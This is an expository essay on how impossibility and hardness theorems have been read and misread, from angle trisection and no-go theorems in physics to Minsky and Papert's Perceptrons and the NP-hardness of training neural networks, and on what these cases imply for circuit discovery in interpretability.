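# How negative theoretical results have redirected research fields, and what that implies for interpretability

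## What a theorem about limits says, and how it gets misread

A negative theorem shows that no one can reach a stated goal, or reach it efficiently, under stated assumptions. Physicists call such results no-go theorems, economists call them impossibility theorems, and computer scientists call them hardness or undecidability results. Some have halted whole lines of research, while others have led researchers to a related problem that they could solve. Computer scientists have recently proved several about neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, and in particular about how far people can work out what a trained network is doing. The older cases are useful for interpreting these new results, because in several of them researchers drew conclusions that the theorem did not support.

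A familiar example from Greek geometry is the problem of cutting an angle into three equal parts with a straightedge and compass. These tools can halve any angle, and for some two thousand years geometers looked for a way to trisect any angle too. Nineteenth-century mathematicians proved that no method using only these tools works for every angle. In the blog post *No-Go Theorems*, the computer scientists Lipton and Regan (2013) point out how much this leaves open. A right angle can be trisected by drawing an equilateral triangle and halving one of its 60-degree corners. With a single mark on the ruler, a geometer can trisect every angle. The theorem rules out only a method that works for every angle and uses nothing but a compass and an unmarked straightedge.

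### Kinds of negative theorem

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than forty results that bear on AI and sorts them by the mechanism behind each. A slightly different sorting is more useful for the history of neural networks.

Some theorems limit what a class of models can represent. A single-layer perceptron, an early neural network that adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold, cannot compute XOR ("one or the other but not both"), whatever its weights. Other theorems show that several requirements, each reasonable alone, cannot all be met together. For example, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets a short list of democratic conditions. Non-identifiability results limit what data can reveal. If two different sources produce exactly the same observations, no amount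 of data can distinguish them, just as nobody can recover two numbers from their sum.

The rest concern computation. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, however long it runs. The standard example is Alan Turing's halting problem, which asks whether a program will ever stop. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. NP-hardness is a milder limit. An algorithm exists, but probably none that is fast on every input. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is NP-hard. Conditional hardness depends on an unproved hypothesis. Backurs and Indyk state the condition in the title of their 2018 paper, *Edit distance cannot be computed in strongly subquadratic time (unless SETH is false)*. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string of text into another.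 SETH, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, was then an open conjecture about how long certain logic problems take.

### How computer scientists grade difficulty

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of values to n true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. A computer can check one assignment quickly, but trying all of them takes 2ⁿ attempts, about 10³⁰ for a hundred variables.

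Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. It is still open, though most researchers expect the answer to be no. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Researchers usually prove this by reduction. They show how to translate any instance of a known NP-hard problem, such as 3-SAT, into an instance of the new problem, so that a fast solver for the new problem would also solve the old one. A problem is NP-complete if it is both NP-hard and in NP.

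The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains harder problems. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) describes this level as the problems that would fall into NP if one had an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP question in a single step. A typical question at this level is whether some choice works against every response. For example, does this image have ten pixels that fix the classifier's output, whatever values the other pixels take? Even checking a proposed set of ten looks hard, because the checker has to rule out that any combination of values for the remaining pixels changes the output.

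Judging a problem's difficulty by input length alone can make it look harder than it is in practice. Barceló and colleagues illustrate this with two NP-complete problems about graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. Vertex cover asks whether some k nodes touch every edge, and clique asks whether some k nodes all have edges to one another. An algorithm solves vertex cover in about 2ᵏ × |G| steps, where |G| is the size of the graph. The exponential part depends only on k, so with k = 10 and a graph of size one million, the algorithm takes about a billion steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. Problems like this are called fixed-parameter tractable. Nobody knows an algorithm for clique that confines the exponential growth to k, and most experts believe none exists. Trying every set of ten nodes in a graph of 1,000 nodes means checking about 2.6 × 10²³ sets. Problems at least as hard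 as clique in this sense are called W[1]-hard.

### Dardashti's analysis

A proof of a limit does not settle what researchers should do next. In *No-Go Theorems*, the philosopher of science Radin Dardashti (2021) studied such proofs in physics and concluded that physicists have often drawn the wrong lesson from them.

Dardashti divides such a theorem into five elements: a goal, physical assumptions, the mathematical structures that represent them, the framework in which the proof takes place and, often, background assumptions. The framework may be a full physical theory, a simplified model or pure mathematics. The derivation does not use the background assumptions, such as the confirmed predictions of quantum mechanics, but nobody wants to contradict them. A no-go result exists when the consequences of the physical assumptions, represented in that way and within that framework, contradict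 the goal or the background assumptions. The proof establishes this contradiction, so at least one element has to be given up, but it does not show which. The physics review *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines no-go theorems in nearly the same terms.

His main case comes from particle physics. In the 1960s physicists wanted to combine two kinds of symmetry: external ones, which concern space and time, and internal ones, which relate different kinds of particle, such as the proton and the neutron. They hoped to explain why those two differ slightly in mass, and to bring more particles under one scheme. After narrower results in 1964 and 1965, Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved in 1967 that, under five conditions, the two kinds of symmetry combine only trivially, with neither affecting the other. Work on the question largely stopped. Between 1971 and 1974, three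 groups with other aims found non-trivial combinations, now called supersymmetry. Their first papers did not cite Coleman and Mandula. The theorem was correct, but Coleman and Mandula had taken for granted that the symmetries are represented by an algebraic structure called a Lie algebra. The three groups used a more general structure, the graded Lie algebra, which had been in the mathematical literature since the mid-1950s.

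In an older and longer-lasting example, John von Neumann claimed in 1932 to have proved that no "hidden variables", unseen quantities that would fix the outcome of each measurement, could complete quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann objected three years later that one of the proof's assumptions amounted to its conclusion. Physicists who had not heard of her objection were still calling the proof decisive in 1963, and John Bell's criticism in 1966 finally changed the general view. But Jeffrey Bub argued in 2010 that Bell had misconstrued von Neumann's claim. Lipton and Regan report meeting the same mistake about a later result, the Kochen–Specker theorem. People take it to exclude all hidden-variable theories, although Bohmian mechanics is a hidden-variable theory and is consistent with it.

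Researchers often give up the goal first because it is the one element that nobody has established yet, while the others look like settled science. Dardashti replies that the others are often much less settled than they look. Some assumptions are there only to make the derivation work; Coleman and Mandula called one of theirs "both technical and ugly". Researchers tend to choose the framework for convenience. Experiments can show that a mathematical structure is too narrow, but not that no wider one would work. One would need to be certain of all these elements to infer that the goal is impossible. A theorem against a strong goal also does not rule out weaker goals, and a weaker goal is enough for some purposes. Dardashti therefore recommends reading a no-go theorem, at first, as a guide to the approaches that remain open.

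The words "at first" matter because if people vary the assumptions for years and every variation fails, the case for impossibility gets stronger. Dardashti's examples are mostly theorems that somebody later got round, so we can't use them to judge how often that happens. Bell's own theorem is the obvious example on the other side. It excludes theories in which hidden variables fix the outcomes and no influence travels faster than light, unless the choice of measurement is correlated with the hidden variables. Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch share much of Dardashti's outlook, but in *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) they accept that physicists generally regard the search for such theories as closed. They compare a theorem's assumptions to the dials of a combination lock, where the proof shows that one setting fails to open it. Cases differ in how many assumptions a researcher can change without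 losing what made the goal worth having.

### What interpretability is, and why safety researchers want it

A neural network consists of simple units (neurons) joined by connections of adjustable strength (weights). Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, and nobody writes down the resulting procedure. Interpretability is the study of how trained models produce their outputs, in terms people can use. Mechanistic interpretability is the more ambitious attempt to recover the network's internal algorithm from its weights and its activations, which are the numbers its neurons produce as it processes an input. A feature is a property that the network represents in those activations, such as a passage being in French. Since one neuron may respond to many unrelated things, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites the activations as sums of a few learned features.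 A circuit is a part of the network said to carry out a given behaviour, and circuit discovery is the search for such a part, usually the smallest that suffices. The hypothesis behind this search, as *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) describes it, is that models may implement their abilities in small subnetworks.

Safety researchers want this because tests show only how a model behaves on the inputs tested. A model might behave badly on other inputs, and an accurate account of its internal algorithm could reveal the bad behavior before it occurs. Adolfi and colleagues list system safety and the detection of vulnerabilities among the uses, and they stress that the methods will have to run on ever larger models, ideally without human involvement. Current methods still fall well short of this, as they often disagree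 with one another and often return circuits that do not behave like the full network.

Theorems about circuit discovery have the structure that Dardashti describes, but their assumptions are mathematical instead of physical. The goal might be a fast procedure that returns the smallest circuit reproducing a network's output. Adolfi and colleagues represent the network as a multilayer perceptron, a stack of layers of neurons, and a circuit as a subset of those neurons. "Fast" means polynomial time on every possible network, and the theorems assume that P ≠ NP. Nobody disputes the proofs, but people disagree about how they apply to the networks that companies train.

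### Overreading and underreading

Overreading a theorem means concluding more than it proves, which leads a field to abandon worthwhile work. Underreading means ignoring a theorem whose assumptions hold, which leaves people relying on guarantees that nobody can give. Amateur geometers underread when they kept producing straightedge-and-compass trisections long after the proof that no such method works for every angle. In interpretability, an underreader would promise a fast method guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in any network, without saying which assumption of the relevant theorem the method avoids.

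The most common way to read too much into a theorem about limits is to treat the worst case as typical. An NP-hardness proof shows that no fast algorithm handles every input, unless P = NP. The hard inputs may be rare or very different from those that arise in practice. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis because, when little is known about a family of problems, it shows which ones are solvable with no further assumptions. They add that experiments suggest real problems are at least this hard. The first argument is sound, but the second relies on the failures of particular methods, which are weaker evidence about what a better method could do.

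People also misread theorems about exact solutions as if they covered approximate ones. Finding the smallest vertex cover is NP-hard, yet a simple routine always finds a cover at most twice that size. It repeatedly picks an edge that the cover does not yet touch and adds both its ends, until no such edge is left. The picked edges share no ends, and any cover must include at least one end of each, so even the smallest cover has at least half as many vertices as the routine's. Some hard problems are also hard to approximate, however, and Adolfi and colleagues prove that several circuit problems are among them.

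A result about one class of models need not apply to another. For example, Barceló and colleagues study the problem of deciding whether changing at most k features of an input can flip a model's decision. They prove that this problem is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons but solvable in polynomial time for decision trees and single-layer perceptrons.

Readers can also misread a theorem by taking its hypothesis for a fact. In an informal summary, Adolfi and colleagues write that NP-hard queries "cannot be computed by polynomial-time algorithms", which is true only if P ≠ NP. The lapse is small because most experts believe that conjecture, but widely believed conjectures do fail. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false. SETH, a stronger hypothesis that implies it, is therefore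 false too. Backurs and Indyk's theorem about edit distance, which assumes SETH, is still correct, but by itself it no longer gives any reason to think the problem is hard.

A formal term can also be misread when it shares its name with a broader concept. Brcic and Yampolskiy's list includes the "unexplainability" of AI, which they mark as unproved. They note that the argument for it equates an explanation with a proof.

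## The book Perceptrons and the retreat from neural networks

Neural network research grew quickly in the early 1960s, had almost stopped by the end of the decade and revived in the 1980s. Leading groups had run into trouble or changed direction years before *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) appeared, largely because nobody knew how to train a network with more than one adjustable layer. In the popular story, funders and researchers gave up on neural networks altogether because the book proved that a simple one cannot compute XOR. The book's theorems are correct, but they do not address the training problem.

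The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in the late 1950s, with money from the US Office of Naval Research (ONR). Its input was a "retina", a grid of points that could each be on or off. Each of its association units responded to some of these points through fixed connections, usually random ones. A response unit fired if the weighted sum of the association units' outputs exceeded a threshold. To train the machine, Rosenblatt showed it examples and changed the weights whenever it answered wrongly. This procedure finds weights that give the right answers after a finite number of corrections if such weights exist, but that guarantee doesn't establish which tasks have them.

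### What a single layer can compute

Take one threshold unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ, where w₁ and w₂ are its weights and θ is its threshold, and otherwise it outputs 0. To compute XOR, it would have to satisfy four inequalities:

- for inputs 0 and 0, the output is 0, so 0 ≤ θ;
- for inputs 1 and 0, the output is 1, so w₁ > θ;
- for inputs 0 and 1, the output is 1, so w₂ > θ;
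- for inputs 1 and 1, the output is 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the fourth inequality, so no weights satisfy all four.

Two units placed between the inputs and the output, now called hidden units, solve the problem. The first fires if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, which means at least one input is on, and the second fires if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, which means both are. The output unit subtracts the second's output from the first's and fires if the result exceeds 0.5.

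Researchers knew about the limits of single-layer networks long before 1969. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), which is based partly on interviews with the people involved, cites a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate the limits of a single layer and noted that networks with intermediate layers can compute any logical function. He wrote that researchers still lacked a general way to train the intermediate layers.

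The new theorems concern larger inputs, and some appeared in print two years before the book. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, studied predicates, meaning yes-or-no properties of a picture, such as "the figure is convex". They defined a perceptron as a machine with two stages. The first stage computes a set of partial predicates, each of which depends on some points of the retina. The second stage takes a weighted sum of the results and compares it with a threshold. Without a limit on the first stage, a perceptron could compute any predicate, because a single partial predicate could be the predicate itself. They therefore limited how many points each partial predicate may depend on. The order of a predicate is the smallest k for which some perceptron computes it using partial predicates that each depend on at most k points.

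By this definition, XOR has order 2. If one partial predicate tests whether both points are on, the vote x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ > 0 is correct in all four cases. So a perceptron in Minsky and Papert's sense can compute XOR, and the popular story is wrong about the machine as well as the date. Some properties that look difficult also have low order. A solid figure is not convex when it contains two points but not their midpoint, so a perceptron can test convexity with partial predicates that each examine only three points.

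Parity is much harder. A perceptron computing it must determine whether the number of black points is odd, and XOR is the case of two points. Minsky and Papert proved that on a retina of n points parity has order n, so at least one partial predicate must depend on the entire picture. Since only the number of black points, m, matters, one can average the weights over all rearrangements of the points, and the total vote then depends only on m. If every partial predicate depends on at most k points, this total is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. It must be above the threshold when m is odd and not when m is even, so it must cross the threshold n times as m goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can do this at most k times, so k is at least n. If each partial predicate tests whether all the points in some set are black, the perceptron needs every such test. A retina of 20 × 20 points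 has more than 10¹²⁰ of them, and the weights grow exponentially as well.

The other main result concerns connectedness, meaning whether a figure is all in one piece. Minsky and Papert first considered perceptrons whose partial predicates each cover only a region of limited width. A figure might have three parallel lines, much longer than that width, with a short link near each end. Each link joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom line.

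If both links go to the top line, the bottom line is loose, so the vote must not exceed the threshold. Moving only the left link down connects the figure, so the vote must rise above the threshold, and only partial predicates near the left end can have changed. Moving only the right link must likewise raise the vote through partial predicates near the right end. If both links move, the two increases add up, because no partial predicate covers both ends. The perceptron therefore classifies the figure as connected, although the top line is now loose. The figure is connected if and only if exactly one link has moved, so the two ends act as the inputs of an XOR.

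A longer proof covers partial predicates that can examine points anywhere on the retina, up to a fixed number, and shows that connectedness has no finite order. On a grid of 2m + 1 rows and 4m² columns, some partial predicate must depend on at least m points. According to the book, a 100 × 100 retina whose opposite edges join up requires partial predicates that each depend on many hundreds of points. A design that works on a small retina will therefore fail on a large enough one unless its partial predicates grow too, and training cannot change this. A serial procedure can decide connectedness by tracing the figure's boundaries one step at a time, with a working memory of only about 27 binary symbols for a 100 × 100 grid. Minsky and Papert wanted to know when parallel computation helps and what resources it requires, and they chose perceptrons as the simplest parallel machines that could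 do anything interesting.

### More than one layer

Minsky and Papert also looked at machines in which every partial predicate is a threshold unit that may depend on the whole retina. These are networks with one hidden layer, and they compute parity easily. In one such network for n points, the first hidden unit fires if at least one point is on, the second if at least two are, and so on up to n. The output unit adds the first, subtracts the second, adds the third, and so on. The total is 1 if an odd number of points are on and 0 otherwise. With two points, this is the XOR network described above. They wrote that even these machines would need exponentially many units to compute connectedness.

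That remark concerns what one hidden layer can represent at a reasonable size. It does not cover deeper networks or whether a network with hidden units can learn, and the book contains no theorem that rules out useful deeper networks or such learning. In the final chapter, Minsky and Papert saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues to carry over to versions with many layers. Their "intuitive judgment" was that this extension was sterile, and they called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem.

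Readers conflated the theorem with the judgment. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, recalled that people took the book as proof that neural networks were finished as models of the mind, although it had shown "something much less than this". The terminology probably contributed. Rosenblatt called a whole family of machines perceptrons, including some with two layers of association units and some with connections inside a layer. Minsky and Papert kept the name in his honor but used it for machines with a single adjustable layer. Someone who knew only Rosenblatt's usage could easily think that a theorem about "perceptrons" covered the whole family. The book's tone did not encourage a narrow reading either. In the introduction, Minsky and Papert dismissed most of the existing literature on perceptrons as "without scientific value".

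### Why the groups changed direction

Rosenblatt attracted wild publicity, and in the popular story he also made wild promises that the book then exposed. At a press event in July 1958, ONR presented a simulated perceptron that had learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of its field, and was right in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. Olazaran explains that the simulated machine judged similarity by how far two shapes overlapped on the retina, so it could not have told triangles from squares of about the same size if they had appeared in random positions.

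Rosenblatt was much more candid in technical work. His 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems, including the lack of an efficient way to train the earlier connections in networks with more layers. He was most pessimistic about separating a figure from its background and recognizing spatial relations, which he called "the most baffling impediments" to progress toward abstract thinking. Separating a figure from its background is closely related to the connectedness problem, on which Minsky and Papert published their theorem five years later. Their proof was a real advance, but it concerned a difficulty that Rosenblatt had already acknowledged in print.

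At Stanford, Bernard Widrow's group had built a network called Madaline and had a reliable rule for training a single layer. The group then tried to train two layers. A small version, with three units in the first layer and one in the second, worked in some experiments, but nobody found a general rule. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and gave this as the main reason for leaving the field. By about 1965 the single-layer rule was succeeding in other applications, and Widrow moved to that work. His group used the rule in antennas that learned to suppress jamming, and engineers at Bell Laboratories used adaptive filters for modems and for removing echoes from long-distance calls. In this account, the obstacle was the lack of a training method, and an impossibility proof played no part.

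Charles Rosen led the third large project, Minos, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). It too was in trouble by the mid-1960s, and its members went on to build Shakey, a robot based on symbolic AI, the rival approach in which a program manipulates symbols according to explicit rules. Rosen remembered Minsky's influence as more direct, saying that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Minsky could have done that without the book, because he had been arguing against perceptrons in public since the late 1950s. He and Rosenblatt, former classmates at the Bronx High School of Science, were known for quarreling at conferences. In a widely read 1961 survey, Minsky wrote that randomly connected networks could "probably never" recognize figures made of two separate parts.

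These recollections date from around 1989, some twenty-five years after the events, when neural networks had become fashionable again, so the details may be unreliable. Minsky told Olazaran that there had been "maybe thousands" of neural network projects in the early 1960s, whereas the 1969 book estimates up to a hundred groups. The evidence does agree on the timing, though. Hawkins's review and Rosenblatt's list were written at the time, and Minsky, who had no obvious reason to play down the book's influence, also said that people were getting worried by 1965. He and Papert began their joint project only in about 1963. Olazaran describes the book as the final push in a crisis that was already well advanced.

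### Money and institutions

Minsky and Papert wrote Perceptrons partly out of concern about how research money was being spent. Papert admitted to "some hostility" behind the research and wrote that it was driven partly by seeing funds and effort wasted on misleading applications. Minsky recalled that neural network researchers were seeking money for bigger machines although the existing ones seemed to be getting nowhere.

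ONR had paid for Rosenblatt's machine, while the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded symbolic AI. According to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, an unsigned web history, Marvin Denicoff, who directed information sciences at ONR, told Olazaran that ARPA's support was much larger. The two agencies' funding was not entirely separate. Minsky and Papert acknowledged in 1967 that their work on the limits of perceptrons had support from Project MAC, an MIT project that ARPA sponsored through ONR contracts. The difference in funding shows that symbolic AI was the stronger competitor, but showing that the book moved any money would take a record of grants falling after 1969 in a way that they had not been falling before.

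Symbolic AI researchers also controlled some of the field's main outlets. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman edited *Computers and Thought*, the most important early collection of AI papers. They left out neural networks because, they explained, progress in that approach was "barely discernible". Olazaran argues that symbolic AI researchers needed to eliminate rival approaches to establish their own, and that Minsky and Papert's criticism had more influence because another approach was ready to replace neural networks.

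Olazaran's explanation depends partly on a theory of science adopted from the start. According to this theory, one side's technical superiority results from how a controversy ends, so it cannot explain why the controversy ended. A study based on this theory cannot easily conclude that technical trouble was the main cause of the retreat, whatever the interviews contain. But Widrow's testimony suggests that technical trouble was the main cause for at least one of the three groups.

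Yuxi Liu mainly blames technical problems for the decline. On the personal site *Yuxi on the Wired*, Liu summarizes the January 2024 essay *The Perceptron Controversy* as arguing that neural network research died in the 1960s "from technical limits to scaling" and came back once a new training method allowed it to scale. Liu therefore agrees with Olazaran that the decline came before the book but gives less weight to institutional power.

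Hardware may not have been what limited neural networks in the 1960s. In a discussion under *The Perceptron Controversy*, a computer engineer argued that special-purpose machines for neural networks would have been very expensive, and that small serial programs made far better use of scarce hardware. Liu answered that the successful networks of the 1990s, with some 20,000 weights, seemed within reach of 1960s machines. Training the backgammon program TD-Gammon took about 2 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations. By Liu's estimate, a machine built from the magnetic cores that SRI was using could have performed about 10⁸ operations per second, enough to finish the training in about two days. Serial programs may still have been better value in 1965, as the engineer argued. But if Liu's estimate is even roughly correct, researchers could have tested networks with hidden layers had they known how to train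 them.

### The authors' defense

Papert thought AI researchers misread *Perceptrons* because they wanted a single mechanism for all of intelligence. This led them to ask whether neural networks were good or bad, while *Perceptrons* examined which tasks they were good for. Papert wrote that more than half of the book consists of "pro-perceptron" findings about what perceptrons can do. The results on convexity are an example.

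This is a fair description of the mathematics but less so of the presentation. The journalist Jeremy Bernstein, who interviewed Minsky at length, wrote that Minsky and Papert had set out to kill the perceptron, "or, at least, to establish its limitations", and that Minsky considered this a service to the AI community. In the introduction, Minsky and Papert described a "therapeutic compulsion" to dispel a mistaken idea of the brain, in which learned information is spread throughout a network. They seem to have hoped both to open a new branch of geometry and to discredit a competitor.

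Minsky and Papert published an expanded edition of Perceptrons in 1988. In a new prologue, they denied that the book had interrupted a promising line of work and argued that progress had already stopped for lack of adequate theory. This account suits them, but Widrow and Hawkins, who had no reason to excuse them, support it. In the epilogue, Minsky and Papert recalled that they had needed many months to prove their intuition about connectedness. They also doubted that the new training methods, which improve a network by small steps, would keep working on larger problems.

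### What reopened the question

The new method was backpropagation. A threshold unit's output jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change in one of its weights usually leaves the output unchanged, and a researcher cannot tell which way to adjust the weight. Backpropagation replaces the jump with a smooth curve. The chain rule can then be used to calculate how the final error depends on each weight in every layer, and training adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Paul Werbos described the method in a 1974 thesis, and Liu thinks he has the best claim to inventing it. It became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks trained this way develop useful hidden units.

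In one of the demonstrations, the network needed 2,232 training steps to learn XOR, each presenting one of the four possible inputs. Papert remarked that believers could take this as proof that neural networks were alive, while sceptics could reply that they were barely alive. It was reasonable to ask in 1988 how the method would scale, but the later success of networks with billions of weights has shown that the sceptics were wrong about scaling.

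Backpropagation lacks the guarantee of success that researchers in the 1960s had wanted. Rosenblatt's procedure was certain to succeed whenever a solution existed, and Widrow's group had hoped for a two-layer rule as dependable as its rule for one layer. Backpropagation can stop at a setting that no small change improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere. The later proof that training a neural network is NP-hard is a reason to doubt that any fast method could offer the guarantee. In Dardashti's terms, researchers kept the aim of training hidden layers and relaxed the demand for certainty. Liu lists fear of such dead ends among the reasons people resisted backpropagation for twenty years, along with bad luck, the assumption that neurons must fire in discrete spikes, and the goal of building logical circuits.

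The revival of neural networks brought a new account of their past. Olazaran quotes a typical short history from 1988, in which Rosenblatt's overselling and then Minsky and Papert's book, misdated to 1968, led to "an almost total shift in research funding". Papert complained that writers on the new networks treated the 1960s as a distant age before the important discoveries. The XOR version is the simplest of these stories and the least plausible. In *The Perceptron Controversy*, Liu recalls hearing it, designing a two-layer network for XOR within minutes, and then realizing that networks of perceptrons can compute any logical function. It is hard to believe that a whole profession abandoned its work over a problem a student can solve so quickly. The story may have lasted because it let researchers in the revived field blame two lost decades on other people's mistake, when the field itself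 had lacked a training method.

### How much the theorem explains

The theorems cannot have driven Widrow away in about 1965, because they were not yet in print. Minsky's earlier arguments may have done some damage, particularly at SRI, but at that stage they were largely conjecture. Any harm from the book must have come later, by discouraging people from returning. Olazaran argues that answering Minsky and Papert became very difficult because they had spent years putting their case into mathematical form. The best evidence for this is that a workable method existed for the twelve years between Werbos's thesis and the revival, and few people took it up. But Liu's list includes other reasons for the delay. The theorem probably explains a small part of the retreat and perhaps a larger part of its length, mostly because people wrongly extended it to networks with many layers.

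Minsky and Papert were right about single-layer machines, and their result was useful. A weighted vote over local features cannot detect connectedness on a large retina, however many features it has and however long it trains. Anyone who kept building larger machines of that kind for such tasks would have missed what the theorem implied, and *Perceptrons* warned against experiments that ignore limits which appear only when a small model grows. Hawkins had drawn the more productive conclusion from the simpler case of XOR in 1961, which was that if one layer is not enough, researchers should look for a way to train two.

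## The proof that training a neural network is NP-hard

Backpropagation could train networks with two layers, but it was slow and could fail. In 1988, two years after the method became widely known, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest asked whether a better algorithm might exist. *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (journal version 1992) proved that no fast algorithm can always succeed, even for a network of three units, unless P = NP. Over the next decade, many machine learning researchers left neural networks for methods with better guarantees, but there is little evidence that they left because of this theorem.

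### The three-node theorem

The network has n inputs, each 0 or 1. Two hidden threshold units receive all the inputs, and an output unit receives only the results of those two. Given a list of inputs labelled positive or negative, the problem is to decide whether any weights and thresholds make the network classify every example correctly.

A year earlier, J. Stephen Judd had shown that a more general problem, in which the network is given along with the examples, is NP-complete. It remains NP-complete even if the network has to get only two-thirds of the examples right. But Judd's networks were irregular and grew with the number of inputs, so small, regular networks might still have been easy to train.

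Blum and Rivest showed that they are not, by a reduction from set splitting. That problem asks whether one can divide some items into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls entirely within one group. László Lovász had already proved it NP-complete. (A recent review, Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, wrongly gives the source problem as three-dimensional matching.)

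The translation assigns one input to each item. Each item gives a negative example with only its input on. Each listed subset gives a positive example with exactly its members' inputs on, and the example with all inputs off is also positive. Suppose the items are a, b and c, and the listed subsets are {a, b} and {b, c}. The negative examples are then 100, 010 and 001, and the positive examples are 000, 110 and 011.

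In the first case, the output unit fires only if both hidden units fire, so both must accept every positive example and at least one must reject each negative example. A valid split, such as a and c in one group and b in the other, provides suitable weights. The first hidden unit fires if −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ is greater than −½. This sum is −1 for 100 and 001, which the unit rejects, and 0, 2 and 2 for the positive examples, which it accepts. The second unit fires if 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ is greater than −½, so it rejects 010 and also accepts the positive examples. In general, each unit gives weight −1 to the items in its own group and weight n to the others.

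Conversely, any weights that fit the examples give a valid split. Each item goes in the group of a hidden unit that rejects its negative example. Suppose some listed subset ended up entirely in one group. That group's unit accepts the all-off example, so its threshold is below zero. It rejects each member's example, so each member's weight is no higher than that threshold. The sum of these negative weights is also no higher than the threshold, so the unit rejects the subset's own example. This is a contradiction, because that example is positive.

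Six more examples, which use three extra inputs, rule out the other functions the output unit could compute. A fast test for whether the network can fit a data set would therefore also solve set splitting.

### Choosing a different network

The theorem applies to a network fixed in advance. Blum and Rivest wrote that a different network and a different encoding of the input might make the same data easy to fit, and they proved this in one case. If the output unit has to compute XOR and inputs may take three values, training the three-node network is again NP-complete. Yet a single threshold unit can fit any data that this network fits, as long as it also receives the product of every pair of inputs. The two hidden units disagree when the product of their weighted sums, each minus its threshold, is negative. That product expands into a weighted sum of inputs and pairs of inputs, which a single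 threshold unit can compute. Linear programming then finds that unit's weights in polynomial time.

Fitting the training data is trivial with enough hidden units. For any string of bits, one can choose weights that make a threshold unit fire for that string alone. A network with one such unit for each positive example, and an output unit that fires if any of them does, fits every data set in which no string is labeled both positive and negative. However, it rejects every positive example that was not in the training data, so it is useless for prediction. Blum and Rivest's theorem is about fitting the training data, and a proof that learning is hard would have to address new examples.

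### Hardness from cryptography

Kearns and Valiant (1994) proved such a theorem in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*. In their model, the learner receives random examples from an unknown distribution. Whatever the distribution, the learner must, with high probability, produce a rule that is rarely wrong on new examples from it. The rule can take any form that a computer can evaluate quickly.

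That freedom matters because some earlier hardness results hold only when the learner's answer is restricted to a particular form. For example, learning rules of the form "all of these conditions hold, or all of those do" is NP-hard if the learner must state its answer in the same form, but takes polynomial time if it can use a different one.

Kearns and Valiant's argument comes from public-key cryptography. Alice publishes a program for encrypting messages to her and keeps the decryption key secret. An eavesdropper, Eve, can use the program to encrypt as many messages as she likes. Each ciphertext and its original message give her an example of the decryption function's input and output. If Eve could learn the function from such examples, she could read Alice's mail. The function is still simple, because a small circuit can compute it with the key.

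Kearns and Valiant looked for the simplest functions that this argument covers. These include functions computed by threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, which they describe as a form of simplified neural network. A fast learner for such circuits could be used to break the RSA cryptosystem and factor certain large numbers, even if its predictions were only slightly better than guessing. The hardness result is therefore conditional. If nobody can do those things efficiently, the result applies to every kind of learner, including networks much larger than the circuit that produced the data.

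### The turn to convex methods

In the 1990s and 2000s many researchers adopted the support vector machine (SVM), which classifies a new input by comparing it with stored training examples and taking a weighted vote. Training an SVM means minimising a convex function, which is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill always leads to the lowest value. A neural network's loss, the function that its training minimises, can have many separate valleys.

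Hardness theorems give little reason to prefer SVMs. Because SVM training is convex, it is guaranteed to find the best weights for a fixed set of comparisons, but those weights may still predict badly. If Kearns and Valiant's assumptions hold, there are simple functions on which any fast method, including an SVM, does hardly better than guessing.

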